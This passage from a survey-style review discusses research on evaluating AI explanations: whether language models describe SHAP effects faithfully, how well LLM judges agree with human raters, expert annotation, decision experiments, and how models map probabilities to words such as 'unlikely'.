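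In *Measuring What LLMs Think They Do*, AlMarri, Ravaut and colleagues (2025) tested four small language models on three tasks: predicting whether Polish companies would go bankrupt, whether borrowers would repay their loans, and whether financial licences in Hong Kong would lapse. They asked each model whether each numerical feature had a positive, negative or neutral effect. They then checked the answer against the correlation between the feature's values and its SHAP values, using 250 cases per task. A correlation above 0.1 counted as positive, one below −0.1 as negative and anything in between as neutral.

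| Model | Agreement, answer only | Agreement, answer with a reason |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 50.0% | 57.2% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 45.6% | 47.2% |
| Mistral 7B | 28.9% | 37.2% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 25.0% | 29.4% |

Guessing among three answers would be right 33% of the time, so Qwen did worse than chance. Asking for a reason raised every model's average, but not its result on every task. Mistral, for example, got 7 of the 20 bankruptcy features right without being asked for a reason, but only 4 when asked for one. The models were often wrong even about the features that most affected their predictions.

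AlMarri and colleagues suspect that the models answered from the names of the features. A word like "profit" or "liabilities" suggests an effect, whether or not the model's predictions follow it. They propose replacing the names with neutral labels to reduce this bias. If they are right, these models, like the narrators that corrected implausible signs, gave the effect one would normally expect instead of the one in the SHAP values.

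However, the study is weak evidence about explanations of individual predictions. The question included a feature's name but no particular company or borrower, so the answers were closer to general expectations than to accounts of a decision. The models were also poor at the tasks, and two of them predicted licence lapses worse than chance. A model whose predictions are nearly random may have no stable pattern to describe.

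*Interpreting LLMs as Credit Risk Classifiers* (AlMarri, Marti and colleagues, 2025) compared three small language models with LightGBM, a conventional prediction model, on loans from the LendingClub platform. LightGBM was more accurate, with an AUC of 0.73 against 0.61 to 0.67 for the language models. The study compares the language models' own accounts with SHAP for only two features. All three models correctly answered that a worse credit grade lowered the predicted chance of repayment. All three also answered that a high ratio of debt to income would lower it, but according to SHAP, high ratios raised Gemma's prediction. The prompt also asked for a written explanation of each estimate, but the study does not report how well those explanations matched the SHAP values.

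Results with newer models are more encouraging. Mayne and colleagues found that models' explanations of their own answers in individual cases helped observers predict their other answers. But some explanations left out a feature that affected the answer. When Claude Sonnet 4.5 predicted people's incomes, one of its explanations mentioned neither race nor marital status, although varying them changed its prediction. A check on the rank, sign and value of the features in that explanation would have found nothing wrong, because it covers only features that the text mentions.

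## 2023 to 2026: machine judges, expert annotators and experiments on decisions

Checks on rank, sign and value compare a narrative with the model it describes, but they don't show whether a reader would trust the narrative or notice if the prediction behind it was wrong. In 2019 Reiter asked whether researchers could estimate such qualities reliably by having people read explanations and rate them. Researchers now often use a language model to produce the ratings instead. This takes even less effort, but the model's ratings are useful only if they match people's ratings and those ratings reflect something that matters.

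### What readers can report

A rating study can measure a doctor's trust in an explanation fairly directly, because she knows her own attitude better than anyone else does. For scrutability, the study collects only her prediction that the explanation would help her catch a mistake, and she may be wrong. Her ratings also can't show whether the model deserves her trust.

Ratings can be consistent without being valid. They are consistent if different people give the same text similar scores, and valid if the scores predict what the researcher wants to know. In *Can Large Language Models Still Explain Themselves?* (Wang, Feldhus and colleagues, 2026), 48 people rated language models' self-explanations for trustworthiness and coherence. Their agreement, measured by Krippendorff's alpha (1 is perfect agreement, 0 is chance), was 0.71 for explanations in sentences and 0.64 for counterfactual examples,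 which are inputs edited slightly to change the model's answer.

That is good agreement for subjective qualities, but readers can agree because a fluent sentence misled them all. Biran and McKeown's stock experiment had already shown that people can feel helped and still make bad decisions.

### How an LLM judge works

An LLM judge is a large language model prompted to grade a text. The prompt describes the task, supplies the case and the explanation, and gives a rubric, a list of criteria with a scale for each. The judge may score one text, choose the better of two, or compare a text with a reference. Explingo's grader, for example, scores one narrative at a time.

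*Can LLM Assist in the Evaluation of the Quality of Machine Learning Explanations?* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) prints a complete prompt for an LLM judge. The prompt gives the average measurements of two species of iris, the measurements of one flower and an explanation of a classifier's prediction for that flower. The judge must first name the species using only the explanation. It then scores five statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree), covering understanding, satisfaction, completeness, usefulness and trust. The last statement is "I trust this explanation to guide my decision-making process."

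The researchers took these statements from work on human readers. A language model's score of 4 for trust is informative only as a prediction of a person's answer, so researchers have to compare it with people's answers.

The choice of criteria matters too. *Rubrik's Cube* (2025) offers a rubric for explanations of any kind, along with 26,000 explanations written by people and six language models. The rubric deliberately assesses general qualities, such as whether an explanation provides evidence, rather than fitness for a specific goal. Reiter holds that an explanation can only be good for some purpose. A text about John's cancer risk could cite plenty of evidence and score high on a general rubric without indicating to him that the calculator had no question about asbestos.

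To validate a judge, researchers have people grade a sample of the same texts and calculate the agreement. A common measure is Cohen's kappa, which allows for agreement by chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Suppose a judge and an expert each call 80% of explanations sufficient. If they chose at random at these rates, they would still agree on 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 68% of the explanations. If they actually agree on 84%, κ is (0.84 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68) = 0.5, which means the judge has achieved only half of the possible improvement over chance.

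### Agreement on explanations

Agreement between machine judges and people varies widely between kinds of explanation. In *From Program Slices to Causal Clarity* (2026), language models explained software failures, and 12 people and several machine judges assessed 24 of the explanations. The judges agreed well with the people on whether an explanation gave the cause and helped a developer act on it. They agreed less on brevity, where the people themselves were never unanimous.

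*Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (2026) studies explanations of circuits, the parts of a neural network that together perform a task. Two machine judges score each explanation, and the lower score counts. One criterion was whether the explanation came with a sound plan for testing it. In a validation study, agreement between the judges and people on this criterion reached a κ of only 0.48, and people also agreed with each other less on it than on other criteria. The official scores therefore exclude it.

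Machine judges did worse on legal reasoning. *Legal Experts Disagree With Rationale Extraction Techniques for Explaining ECtHR Case Outcome Classification* (2026) tested passages that programs had selected as the reasons for predicted outcomes at the European Court of Human Rights. Judges built on Llama and Mixtral agreed with a legal expert at a κ between 0.2 and 0.4. Gemma did very poorly at judging whether the passages were sufficient until the prompt included examples of the expert's comments. The test covered only 30 documents, so these low figures are uncertain. The models also often disagreed with each other about the same document.

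Wang, Feldhus and colleagues report the least encouraging result, from a study of quantization, which stores a language model's numbers less precisely to save memory. People rated explanations from the full-precision models up to 8.5% more trustworthy and coherent than those from the quantized models. Several language models rated the same explanations and generally agreed with each other, with κ mostly above 0.69 for coherence. But their ratings correlated weakly or even negatively with the human ratings, and none of the correlations was statistically significant.

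Adding more judges would not have revealed the problem, because the judges seemed to share the same errors. The test was hard because the explanations differed only slightly in quality. The judges might have easily recognised a terrible explanation, but a developer comparing two versions of a program usually has to detect small differences like these.

A judge that works for one kind of explanation can also fail on another. Wang, Li and colleagues asked 38 people and two language models about LIME tables, which list the importance of each measurement, and about explanations that showed similar flowers. The table below gives the statements on which a judge's average score did not differ significantly from people's:

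| Judge | LIME tables | Similar flowers |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | All five | Understanding only |
| Mistral 7.2B | Understanding only | All five |

A developer who had validated GPT-4o on LIME tables would have been wrong to rely on it for similar flowers. Even matching averages are weak evidence, because a judge can match people's average score and still disagree with them on individual texts. If people score two explanations 1 and 5 and a judge scores them 5 and 1, both averages are 3.

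### Length and other biases

Earlier research on chatbot answers found that machine judges can favour longer texts, the first of two texts or texts written by their own model. A developer can present each pair in both orders and use a judge from a different model family than the writer, but length is harder to control. Wang, Feldhus and colleagues suspect that their judges relied on surface features such as length and fluency when the real differences were subtle, but they did not test this.

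A bias towards length would be particularly harmful when judging explanations. *Rubrik's Cube* found that language models' poor explanations were poor mainly because they were not concise, and rarely because of word choice or cohesion. Judges may therefore be weakest at detecting the most common fault. A developer can avoid the bias when measuring length by counting words with an ordinary program, as Explingo does, although a word count does not identify which words are unnecessary.

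### How often researchers validate their judges

*What Are We Measuring in NLG?* (Yang, Feldhus and colleagues, 2026) examined 14,171 papers from four language-processing conferences between 2020 and 2025, and analysed the 3,334 that dealt with common NLG tasks. About 95% of these used automatic metrics, and BLEU and ROUGE remained popular alongside newer ones. LLM judges appeared in less than 1% of papers before 2023 and in 46% in 2025. The share of papers using human evaluation fell from 51% to 43% over the whole period.

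After allowing for year, task and conference, papers that used a machine judge were 1.28 times as likely to include human evaluation as papers that didn't. The papers therefore don't clearly show that judges are replacing people, and something else must explain at least part of the decline in human evaluation.

The larger problem is that researchers often use a judge without checking it. Of the 3,334 papers Yang and colleagues examined, 679 used a judge, and 254 of those (37%) compared it with human evaluation. Yang and colleagues report a figure below 8% because they divide by all 3,334 papers. Another 179 papers used both a judge and human evaluation but did not compare them. Three-quarters of these measured at least one quality both ways, so the researchers could probably have made the comparison with data they already had.

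Yang and colleagues also collected figures from 70 papers on how well machine judges agreed with people. Correlations were moderately high for overall quality. For fluency and coherence, the median correlation was around 0.4 or lower, and results varied widely between studies. Judges also matched people poorly on whether a text was useful for a task, which is what a developer of explanations most needs to know. True agreement may be lower still, since researchers have less reason to publish a comparison in which their judge did poorly.

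Yang and colleagues used language models to extract the data for this study and checked the results against human readers. The models agreed with the readers 95% of the time on whether a paper used a judge. But when asked for the agreement figures, a model found about four per paper where people found fourteen, mainly because converting the PDFs to text had lost the tables. The researchers therefore used the figures people had collected.

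### Automated scores in industry

Companies still have practical reasons to use automated judges. For *ExCritique*, Hossain, Mudireddy and Hoque (2026) interviewed nine AI researchers and practitioners. The five at large technology companies said automated judges were "almost always the default" for open-ended text, because they needed results quickly and could rarely collect human ratings. Academics were more willing to collect them. One professor has people label a small sample and compares their labels with the automated scores for the rest.

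The nine interviews show why people keep using scores they find hard to interpret, but not how common this is across the industry. One participant said his team usually samples examples because nobody has time to read them all. Another wanted the system to explain how it had arrived at each score. Three of the nine participants had never evaluated explanations directly.

Hossain and colleagues built a tool for this purpose, ExCritique, which displays explanations of answers about pictures together with three automated scores:

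- Visual Fidelity is the share of the explanation's claims about the picture that another model confirms.
- Contrastiveness measures how strongly the explanation supports the chosen answer compared with the alternatives.
- Concept Attribution is the share of relevant things in the picture that the explanation mentions.

In one example, a model said that a cow and a sheep had a symbiotic relationship, when the correct answer was that they competed. The explanation received a perfect 1.00 for Concept Attribution, simply because it mentioned both animals. For Contrastiveness, the program estimated how well the explanation supported each answer, with 0.915 for symbiosis and 0.995 for competition:

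0.915 / (0.915 + 0.995) = 0.48

This low score is correct because the explanation argued for both answers. Visual Fidelity was also low, at 0.33, but partly because a photograph cannot confirm general claims about how grazing animals interact. A correct explanation might have lost points for the same reason.

High scores could be equally misleading. In another example, a model answered that two solutions had the same concentration of green particles, although one had more particles in the same volume. Its explanation scored 1.00 for Contrastiveness because it was a clear argument for the wrong answer.

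In a test of the tool, 16 people looked for faulty explanations or doubtful scores, spending ten minutes with ExCritique and ten with a spreadsheet-like interface. They reported an average of 2.44 problems when using ExCritique and 1.69 when using the other interface. They also felt they understood the explanations' quality better with ExCritique, but their trust in the automated scores did not change significantly. Nobody checked whether the reported problems were real, so the increase may include false alarms.

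Participants inspected about six examples in ten minutes with ExCritique. At that rate, one person would need about 27 hours to inspect a thousand, which explains why companies want automated scores even when they doubt them.

### Building a judge from human feedback

The rubrics for most judges come from a researcher's idea of quality. Ryan, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *AutoMetrics*, instead start from examples that people have already rated, and search for criteria that predict the ratings. About 80 examples are enough, since more data brought little improvement in their tests. The method has four steps:

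- A language model proposes criteria and turns them into 17 LLM judges.
- A search step selects 30 promising measures from these judges and a collection of 48 existing metrics.
- A regression finds the five measures that best predict the human ratings and gives each a weight.
- The program writes a report on the chosen measures, so that the developer can reject any that make no sense.

The final score is a weighted sum. For explanations, "states which facts lowered the risk" might have a large weight and "avoids technical terms" a small one.

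Ryan and colleagues tested the method with Kendall's tau, which compares every pair of texts:

τ = (pairs in the same order − pairs in the opposite order) / all pairs

If there are no ties, a τ of 0.38 means that the score puts 69% of pairs in the same order as people do, compared with 50% for random guessing. These are the results with the language model Qwen3-32B:

| Task | Single LLM judge | AutoMetrics |
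|---|---|---|
| Simplifying sentences | 0.29 | 0.32 |
| Helpful chatbot answers | 0.33 | 0.34 |
| Product descriptions | 0.27 | 0.38 |
| Code completion | 0.03 | 0.15 |
| Travel planning | 0.28 | 0.37 |

AutoMetrics did better on every task, but the margins of error overlap on all except code completion. With GPT-4o-mini, it did much worse than a single judge on travel planning (−0.03 against 0.20). Ryan and colleagues claim an improvement of up to 33.4%, but their figures for product descriptions give 40%. Either percentage makes the results sound stronger than they are, because with a τ of 0.38 many pairs are still in the wrong order.

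None of the tasks involved explanations, so a developer would have to test the method on her own texts. Any weakness in the ratings would also affect the method's results. For example, if readers approve of explanations that sound confident, the regression will give more weight to measures of confidence.

An experiment by Ryan and colleagues suggests a way around this. They built measures for a program that handles airline customers' requests, using records of whether it had completed each request correctly. When they used these measures to improve the program, its success rate on 25 test tasks rose from 60% to 72%, about as much as when they used the correct outcomes directly. A developer of explanations could similarly collect cases in which readers caught or missed an error, and look for measures that predict whether readers will catch one. The developer would need to run a decision experiment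 to collect the data, but could reuse the resulting score many times.

### Why experts mark errors instead of giving ratings

In a 2026 paper on the past and future of NLG evaluation, Reiter observes that LLM judges work well in some cases and badly in others, and that many researchers use them without checking them. He also sees problems with ordinary human ratings. Language models nearly always write fluently, so asking whether a text is readable reveals little. The remaining faults are false statements, omissions and content that is wrong for the situation, which a casual reader can easily miss. Crowd workers may also have a language model do the rating, in which case validating a judge against their ratings would only compare one language model with another.

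Reiter therefore welcomes a shift towards annotation, in which people who know the subject mark specific problems in a text. Suppose that a program writes this about John: "He has smoked for 50 years, which has scarred his lungs, so he will probably develop lung cancer." An annotator with the calculator's inputs and output might record:

| Passage | Problem |
|---|---|
| "which has scarred his lungs" | Nothing in the input supports this |
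| "will probably develop" | The calculator gave a risk of 6% |
| (missing) | No mention that his family history lowered the risk |

A crowd worker might give the sentence 6 out of 7 for clarity and 5 for accuracy. Those scores would not tell the developer what to fix, whereas each annotation identifies something to change. Annotation also suits fluent text because the annotator has to check each claim and is less likely to be swayed by a good overall impression.

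Even subject experts cannot judge from the text alone whether an explanation is faithful to the model. They need reliable attributions, or a test that changes an input and reruns the model. Experts can also disagree about what counts as an error, so researchers still need more than one annotator.

Rare errors are another difficulty. Reiter argues that a medical system is unacceptable if it gives harmful output in even 0.1% of cases. An expert who reads 100 texts from a system with that error rate has less than a 10% chance of seeing a harmful one (1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.095). To be 95% confident that the rate is below 0.1%, she would have to read about 3,000 texts and find no harmful ones. Automated judges could help by selecting suspicious texts for her to read, but only if they can detect the harmful ones. Reiter expects developers will also have to monitor systems after release.

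### Accuracy, reliance and trust

An annotated text may be free of errors and still lead to a bad decision. To find out whether it does, researchers need a task-based evaluation that separately records how often people are right, how often they follow wrong advice and how much they say they trust the system.

Suppose an AI answers 100 yes-or-no questions and gets 80 right. Without explanations, people accept 70 of the right answers and 10 of the wrong ones. With persuasive explanations, they accept 78 of the right answers and 18 of the wrong ones.

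| | Without explanations | With explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers accepted (of 80) | 70 | 78 |
| Wrong answers rejected (of 20) | 10 | 2 |
| Correct decisions | 80 | 80 |

People now accept 90% of the wrong answers instead of 50%. A study that measured only accuracy would find no effect, and one that measured only trust would probably find an improvement. With an AI that was right only 60% of the time, the same change in behavior would lower people's accuracy from 72.5% to 62.5%.

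Bansal and colleagues reported a similar pattern in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (2021). People solved problems with help from an AI that was about as accurate as they were. The AI's help improved their results, but adding explanations did not improve them further. Explanations made people more likely to accept the AI's answer, whether it was right or wrong.

*Beware of "Explanations" of AI* (Martens, Shmueli and colleagues, 2025) suggests that a doctor may accept flawed treatment advice because the explanation fits her understanding of the disease, even though the model's actual reasoning does not. This is an argument rather than an experimental result. It makes it more worrying that some language models that narrate SHAP values change implausible effects into plausible ones, because the change removes the conflict that might have made the doctor suspicious.

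Wang, Li and colleagues' iris experiment measured people's accuracy separately from their ratings, which included trust. In this simple task, ratings and decisions agreed. Having an explanation rather than none significantly affected both accuracy and ratings, and neither differed significantly between explanations that used LIME tables and those that showed similar flowers.

The explanations supported the correct species for all six flowers, so the experiment could not show whether explanations make people accept wrong predictions. A participant who trusted every explanation would have appeared to judge them very well. Most participants were researchers or students, and none of the explanations was a narrative.

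GPT-4o's ratings for trust and usefulness differed sharply depending on whether it had an explanation, but its accuracy did not. Both language models' accuracy differed significantly from people's in every condition, so neither model could have replaced the participants in a decision experiment.

### Simulated readers and real ones

Language models can be poor substitutes for human participants, though researchers may still be tempted to use them because they are cheap and always available. Reiter cites Bean and colleagues' *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (2026), a randomised study of how well language models answer health questions based on written scenarios. The models did well when they received the scenario directly and when another language model played the patient, but the results were much worse with human users.

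Reiter attributes the difference to the confused way people often communicate. A simulated patient may list every relevant symptom clearly, while a person leaves some out or misunderstands a question. Even Bean and colleagues' participants were acting out scenarios, and Reiter would prefer studies of patients with their own health problems.

The study tested conversations about health, but a similar gap could arise with explanations of predictions. For example, a simulated reader might correctly interpret the phrase "even if", which confused many of Sivaprasad and colleagues' participants.

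Simulated tests sometimes agree with tests on people. Self-explanations helped simulated observers predict a model's answers in Mayne and colleagues' study, and they helped human observers do the same in Hong and Roth's. A simulated test is therefore a reasonable way to choose explanations, as long as they are then tested with people.

### Matching the test to the purpose

How much evidence a developer needs depends on what the explanation is for. Martens, Shmueli and colleagues list five purposes: gaining acceptance for a system, justifying individual decisions, revealing errors, improving the model and helping people learn over time. Ratings come closest to measuring acceptance and are a poor guide to the other four.

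| Purpose | Most direct test | What a validated LLM judge could do |
|---|---|---|
| Gaining acceptance | Ratings from the intended readers, and whether they go on using the system | Predict ratings of new drafts |
| Justifying a decision | Expert annotation of the text against the model's inputs and attributions | Select doubtful texts for the expert |
| Revealing errors | Whether readers reject wrong predictions and accept right ones | Screen drafts, if its scores predict how many errors readers catch |
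| Improving the model | Whether developers find and correct faults | Group similar complaints about many texts |
| Learning over time | Performance on later cases without the explanation | Little, until someone compares its scores with what people learn |

A new wording may raise readers' trust and also lead them to accept more wrong predictions. A developer who relied on a judge trained to predict trust would miss the second effect, however closely the judge matched human ratings.

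For John's calculator, a test of scrutability could include patients with years of asbestos exposure at work, which the calculator does not ask about. Doctors would see each patient's history, the predicted risk and one of two explanations, and decide whether to rely on the prediction. The test would also need patients for whom the prediction was sound, since otherwise a doctor who rejected every prediction would get a perfect score. Such tests are expensive, as BT45's developers found, so it makes sense to remove the worst explanations beforehand with annotation and a validated judge.

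## 2024 to 2026: how language models choose words for probability

A rule-based program turns a number into a word using a rule its developer wrote, such as a membership function. A language model has no such rule unless the prompt includes one, so it may call John's 6% risk of lung cancer "unlikely" and then write "a small chance" for the next patient with the same risk.

When a language model puts a probability into words, three separate questions arise. Does it use the same word whenever it gets the same number? Do its words follow the order of the numbers, so that a patient with a 30% risk never gets a milder word than one with a 10% risk? Do readers infer roughly the number the model started from?

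A writer can use probability words consistently and in the right order, and readers can still misunderstand them. The European Union's terms for side effects are consistent and ordered, and they define "common" as a risk of 1% to 10%. But lay readers take "common" to mean 59% on average, according to figures in *Large Language Models and Communication of Medical Probabilities* (Jackson, Andreadis and Ancker, 2025).

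### Nine models and 100 distributions

In *Consistent but Miscalibrated*, Cerda-Mardini, Chandar and Madathil (2026) tested nine language models on the first two questions. They simulated a prediction model that returns 100 slightly different estimates of an event's probability, as some models do to indicate uncertainty. Each language model had to pick one word for the likelihood of the event and another for the uncertainty of the prediction.

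The likelihood of an outcome can differ from the certainty of the prediction. Sivaprasad and Reiter describe a decision tree that predicts a low risk of heart disease for two groups of patients, one based on 1,519 records and the other on 19. The likelihood word would be "low" for both, but the second prediction is less certain.

Cerda-Mardini and colleagues drew their estimates from Beta distributions, which are curves over the probabilities from 0 to 1. Each curve has a mode m, where it peaks, and a "prior sample size" k, which makes it narrower as it grows. These set the curve's two standard parameters:

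α = m(k − 2) + 1

β = (1 − m)(k − 2) + 1

Combining ten modes from 0.05 to 0.95 with ten values of k from 50 to 950 gave 100 distributions. The prompts presented these as predictions about floods, cancer, severe allergic reactions to a drug, gambling, restaurants or sightings of the northern lights. The flood prompt listed estimates such as 0.08, 0.06 and 0.12.

Each scale had seven terms. The likelihood scale ran from "exceptionally unlikely" through "about as likely as not" to "virtually certain". The uncertainty scale ran from "completely certain" to "completely uncertain", with "somewhat certain" and "somewhat uncertain" near the middle. Each model answered every prompt ten times at each of ten temperatures (the setting that controls how random its output is), for a planned total of 100 × 6 × 10 × 10 = 60,000 answers per model.

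The consistency score is the share of pairs of repeated answers that match. Ten answers make 45 pairs, so if nine are "unlikely" and one is "very unlikely", 36 pairs match and the score is 0.80. The calibration score measures whether the words express higher probabilities as the numbers increase. Both scores range from 0 to 1.

| Model | Likelihood, consistency | Likelihood, calibration | Uncertainty, consistency | Uncertainty, calibration |
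|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 1.00 | 0.96 | 1.00 | 0.37 |
| Qwen3 32B | 0.75 | 0.78 | 0.60 | 0.33 |
| Qwen3 4B | 0.81 | 0.70 | 0.88 | 0.11 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 0.94 | 0.57 | 0.89 | 0.23 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.92 | 0.51 | 0.89 | 0.12 |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.67 | 0.42 | 0.79 | 0.19 |
| Olmo 3 7B | 0.45 | 0.39 | 0.45 | 0.28 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.93 | 0.28 | 0.85 | 0.07 |
| DeepSeek R1 7B | 0.96 | 0.18 | 0.49 | 0.28 |

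GPT-5.4 always chose the same likelihood word for a given mode, and its words moved up the scale in steps. Consistency alone doesn't ensure that a model's words follow the numbers. DeepSeek R1 7B nearly always repeated its likelihood word, but its words hardly followed them. Most of these models are small, so the table is better evidence about cheap models that a hospital might run itself than about the best ones available.

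Every model scored poorly on uncertainty. They mostly chose moderate terms such as "somewhat certain", regardless of the distribution. The context affected most models' scores, but in no regular pattern. Higher temperatures made the models less consistent but slightly better calibrated, probably because the extra randomness led them to use terms they otherwise avoided.

Cerda-Mardini and colleagues tested whether the models had trouble extracting the mode and the spread from 100 raw numbers. They added m and k to the prompt, and no model's scores improved. They concluded that the difficulty lies in choosing the word. This is convincing for likelihood, since a model that is given "0.85" and still chooses badly has not failed at extracting the statistic. It is less convincing for uncertainty, because a prior sample size of 550 has no everyday meaning, and the number alone doesn't show whether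 "somewhat certain" or "highly certain" is the right phrase.

### What the calibration score measures

To calculate the score, the researchers grouped the distributions by the word that the model had chosen, then compared every pair from different groups. A pair earns one point if the distribution with the higher word also has the higher mode, half a point for a tie and nothing otherwise. For uncertainty, they compared k instead. A penalty then lowers the score of a model that leaves words unused:

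score = (points / pairs) × ln(words used) / ln 7

A model that picked at random from all seven words would score about 0.5. One that used only two words, in perfect order, would score ln 2 / ln 7 = 0.36. A low score can therefore mean disordered words, a small vocabulary or both, and the two problems need different fixes.

The penalty is reasonable for likelihood, because the modes run from 5% to 95% and a model that calls both 55% and 95% "likely" has lost information. For uncertainty, it expects the models to use words that the distributions may not deserve. The spread of a Beta distribution is

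standard deviation = √(mean × (1 − mean) / (k + 1))

Near 50%, the standard deviation is about 7 percentage points when k is 50 and 1.6 points when k is 950. Even in the experiment's widest distribution, which has its mode at 55%, about 95% of the estimates fall between 41% and 68%. "Completely uncertain" would better suit a flat distribution, in which every probability from 0% to 100% is equally likely and the standard deviation is 29 points, but the experiment included nothing close to that. A careful human writer might have called nearly all 100 distributions "somewhat certain" or "highly certain", and would have received a low score.

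One of the researchers' six further checks shows that the original measure was partly responsible for the low scores. A distribution near 5% is narrower than one near 50% with the same k, so a model that judged the spread correctly could lose points. When the researchers scored the words against the actual spread, GPT-5.4 rose from 0.37 to 0.57 and Qwen3 32B from 0.33 to 0.54. Putting three words in perfect order would give a score of 0.56, so GPT-5.4 may have ordered a few moderate words quite well.

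Another check varied the penalty. GPT-5.4 still came first without it, but coming first does not show how good its order was. A third check cut each scale to five terms, and no model then scored above 0.24 for uncertainty. But the researchers had removed "somewhat certain" and "somewhat uncertain", which the models had relied on. A model that sensibly called everything "highly certain" would have scored zero.

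None of the checks used wider distributions, so the study does not show whether the models would recognise a prediction that really was "completely uncertain".

The remaining evidence on likelihood favours GPT-5.4. Cerda-Mardini and colleagues compared the models' words with numerical ranges from the IPCC and from risk researchers. GPT-5.4's words were off by 8 percentage points on average, compared with 24 to 41 points for seven other models. The models generally tended to overstate the likelihood. But official ranges are a poor guide to how readers understand these words, because readers often interpret the IPCC's terms differently from how the IPCC defines them.

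### The numbers that models and people attach to words

Readers have a good chance of understanding what a model means by "unlikely" if they attach the same number to the word as the model does. In *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?*, Petridis, Pelechrinis and Obradovic (2026) asked 19 models what probability each of 11 expressions stands for and compared the answers with averages from 20 older studies of people.

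On average, the models put the expressions in the same order as people did, and their numbers matched people's for "impossible", "even chance" and "certain". For most of the rest, the models gave higher numbers than people. The largest gap was for "possible", which the models put at about 51% and people at 37%. Some people place "possible" near zero and others near 50%.

Petridis and colleagues warn that if a model means a higher probability by "unlikely" than patients do, "side effects are unlikely" will reassure them too much. The researchers suspected that this gap was larger for negative words such as "unlikely" than for positive ones, but the difference was only about two points, and it was not significant when the models also had to explain their answers.

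The results for medical questions look different. In March 2025, Jackson and colleagues asked four chatbots (ChatGPT-4o, Gemini 2.0, Grok 2.0 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet) to interpret ten terms for medical risks. Some of their results, in per cent, were:

| Term | Lay readers | Average of the chatbots | Lowest and highest chatbot | EU guideline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rare | 10.0 | 4.2 | 1.6–6.0 | 0.01–0.1 |
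| Unlikely | 17.7 | 19.2 | 18.0–20.5 | none |
| Possible | 43.3 | 30.0 | 13.8–55.5 | none |
| Common | 58.7 | 36.2 | 16.5–65.5 | 1–10 |
| Likely | 71.9 | 69.1 | 66.8–74.2 | none |
| Very likely | 84.3 | 82.2 | 77.0–90.0 | none |

In this study, the chatbots' average for "possible" was well below the human average, but in Petridis and colleagues' study it was well above. The two studies used different models, prompts and human averages, so a particular system's average could be above or below the human one. A developer therefore can't correct the difference by adding or subtracting a few points.

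Jackson and colleagues also varied how serious the illness was and how anxious the patient sounded. This significantly changed the number given in 33 of the 40 combinations of chatbot and term. When the prompt did not require a number, ChatGPT-4o gave none in 94% of cases and Claude gave none in 31%. The chatbots were less likely to give a number when the patient sounded anxious.

The chatbots' interpretations were closer to those of lay readers than to the EU guideline, which worries the researchers. A patient who asks a chatbot what "common" means on a leaflet may get a probability several times too high. But when a model uses these words in its own output, agreement with lay readers is an advantage, because they would understand the words as intended.

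Matching people's average interpretation of a probability word is of limited use, because that average varies between studies. *Imprecision and Preferences in Interpretation of Verbal Probabilities in Health* (Andreadis, Chan and colleagues, 2021) reviewed 33 studies of lay readers. The average probability readers assigned to "rare" ranged from 7% to 21% between studies, and the average for "common" ranged from 34% to 71%.

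Older models did worse on common words. *An Evaluation of Estimative Uncertainty in Large Language Models* (Tang, Shen and Kejriwal, 2024) compared GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 with 123 people on 17 probability expressions. GPT-3.5 differed significantly from the people on 11 and GPT-4 on 12, including a 15-point difference in the median for "likely".

The study also gave GPT-4 data to describe. One question listed the heights of 20 specimens, 12 of them below 99. GPT-4 had to choose one of five phrases, ranging from "almost certainly" to "almost certainly not", for how likely the next specimen was to be below 99. It did better than chance, but it often kept the same phrase when the question changed enough to call for a stronger one.

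### From a number to a word and back

Petridis and colleagues ran a second test that comes closer to asking whether a reader could recover the number. They gave a model a random number from 0 to 100 and asked for a word. In a separate query, they gave the same model its own word and asked for a number. The average distance between the two numbers was:

| Model | Average error, in percentage points |
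|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 4.5 |
| GPT-5.4 | 5.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 6.6 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 15.0 |
| Gemma 4 8B | 20.7 |
| Mistral 7B | 27.0 |
| Llama 3 8B | 27.7 |

A model that always answered 50, whatever the word, would have an average error of 25 points, and the last two did worse. Some error is unavoidable because each word has to cover a range of numbers. GPT-5.4 returned only nine different numbers, so its average error could not have been lower than about 2.8 points.

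GPT-5.4 also almost always used the same word for the same number, in line with its perfect consistency in the other study. Gemma 4 8B used about three different expressions in five attempts.

The larger models can evidently interpret their own words, but a patient may interpret them differently. The test used no human readers and didn't say what the numbers referred to. Petridis and colleagues cite work by Belem and colleagues in which models gave the same expression a higher probability when it accompanied a statement they treated as true. People did this much less. A model that narrates predictions might therefore choose a stronger word for a plausible prediction than for a surprising one with the same probability, though the experiment by Belem and colleagues didn't test how models choose words.

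### Hedges and a model's own confidence

When a language model explains its own answer, a hedge such as "probably" should reflect how confident the model is that the answer is right. Asking the model to state its confidence as a number does not work well. Cerda-Mardini and colleagues cite a 2023 study in which models reported an average confidence of 94% in their explanations, regardless of how good the explanations were.

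Researchers can instead use the probabilities that a model assigns to its possible answers. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) treated these probabilities as the model's confidence and compared them with the confidence that readers inferred from the text. GPT-3.5 and PaLM 2 answered multiple-choice questions, and a version of GPT-4o answered trivia questions. Across the main experiments, 301 participants read answers with their explanations and estimated the chance that each answer was correct.

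With ordinary explanations, people greatly overestimated how often the answers to the multiple-choice questions were right. This may be partly because the researchers chose many questions on which the models were unsure. As a result, GPT-3.5 and PaLM 2 were right only about half the time, which participants had no reason to expect.

Comparing right answers with wrong ones avoids this problem. In randomly chosen pairs of one right and one wrong answer, the models' own confidence was higher for the right answer 75% to 78% of the time. Readers' confidence was higher for the right answer only 59% to 60% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. The models' confidence contained useful information about which answers to doubt, but very little of it reached readers.

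In a second experiment, the responses began with "I am not sure", "I am somewhat sure" or "I am sure". Some gave only this statement and the answer, in about nine words, and others added a short or long explanation. Readers were more confident when the opening words expressed more certainty and when the response was longer. The long explanations did not help them tell right answers from wrong ones (54%, compared with 57% for the statement and answer alone). This matters for developers who expect fuller explanations to make readers more careful.

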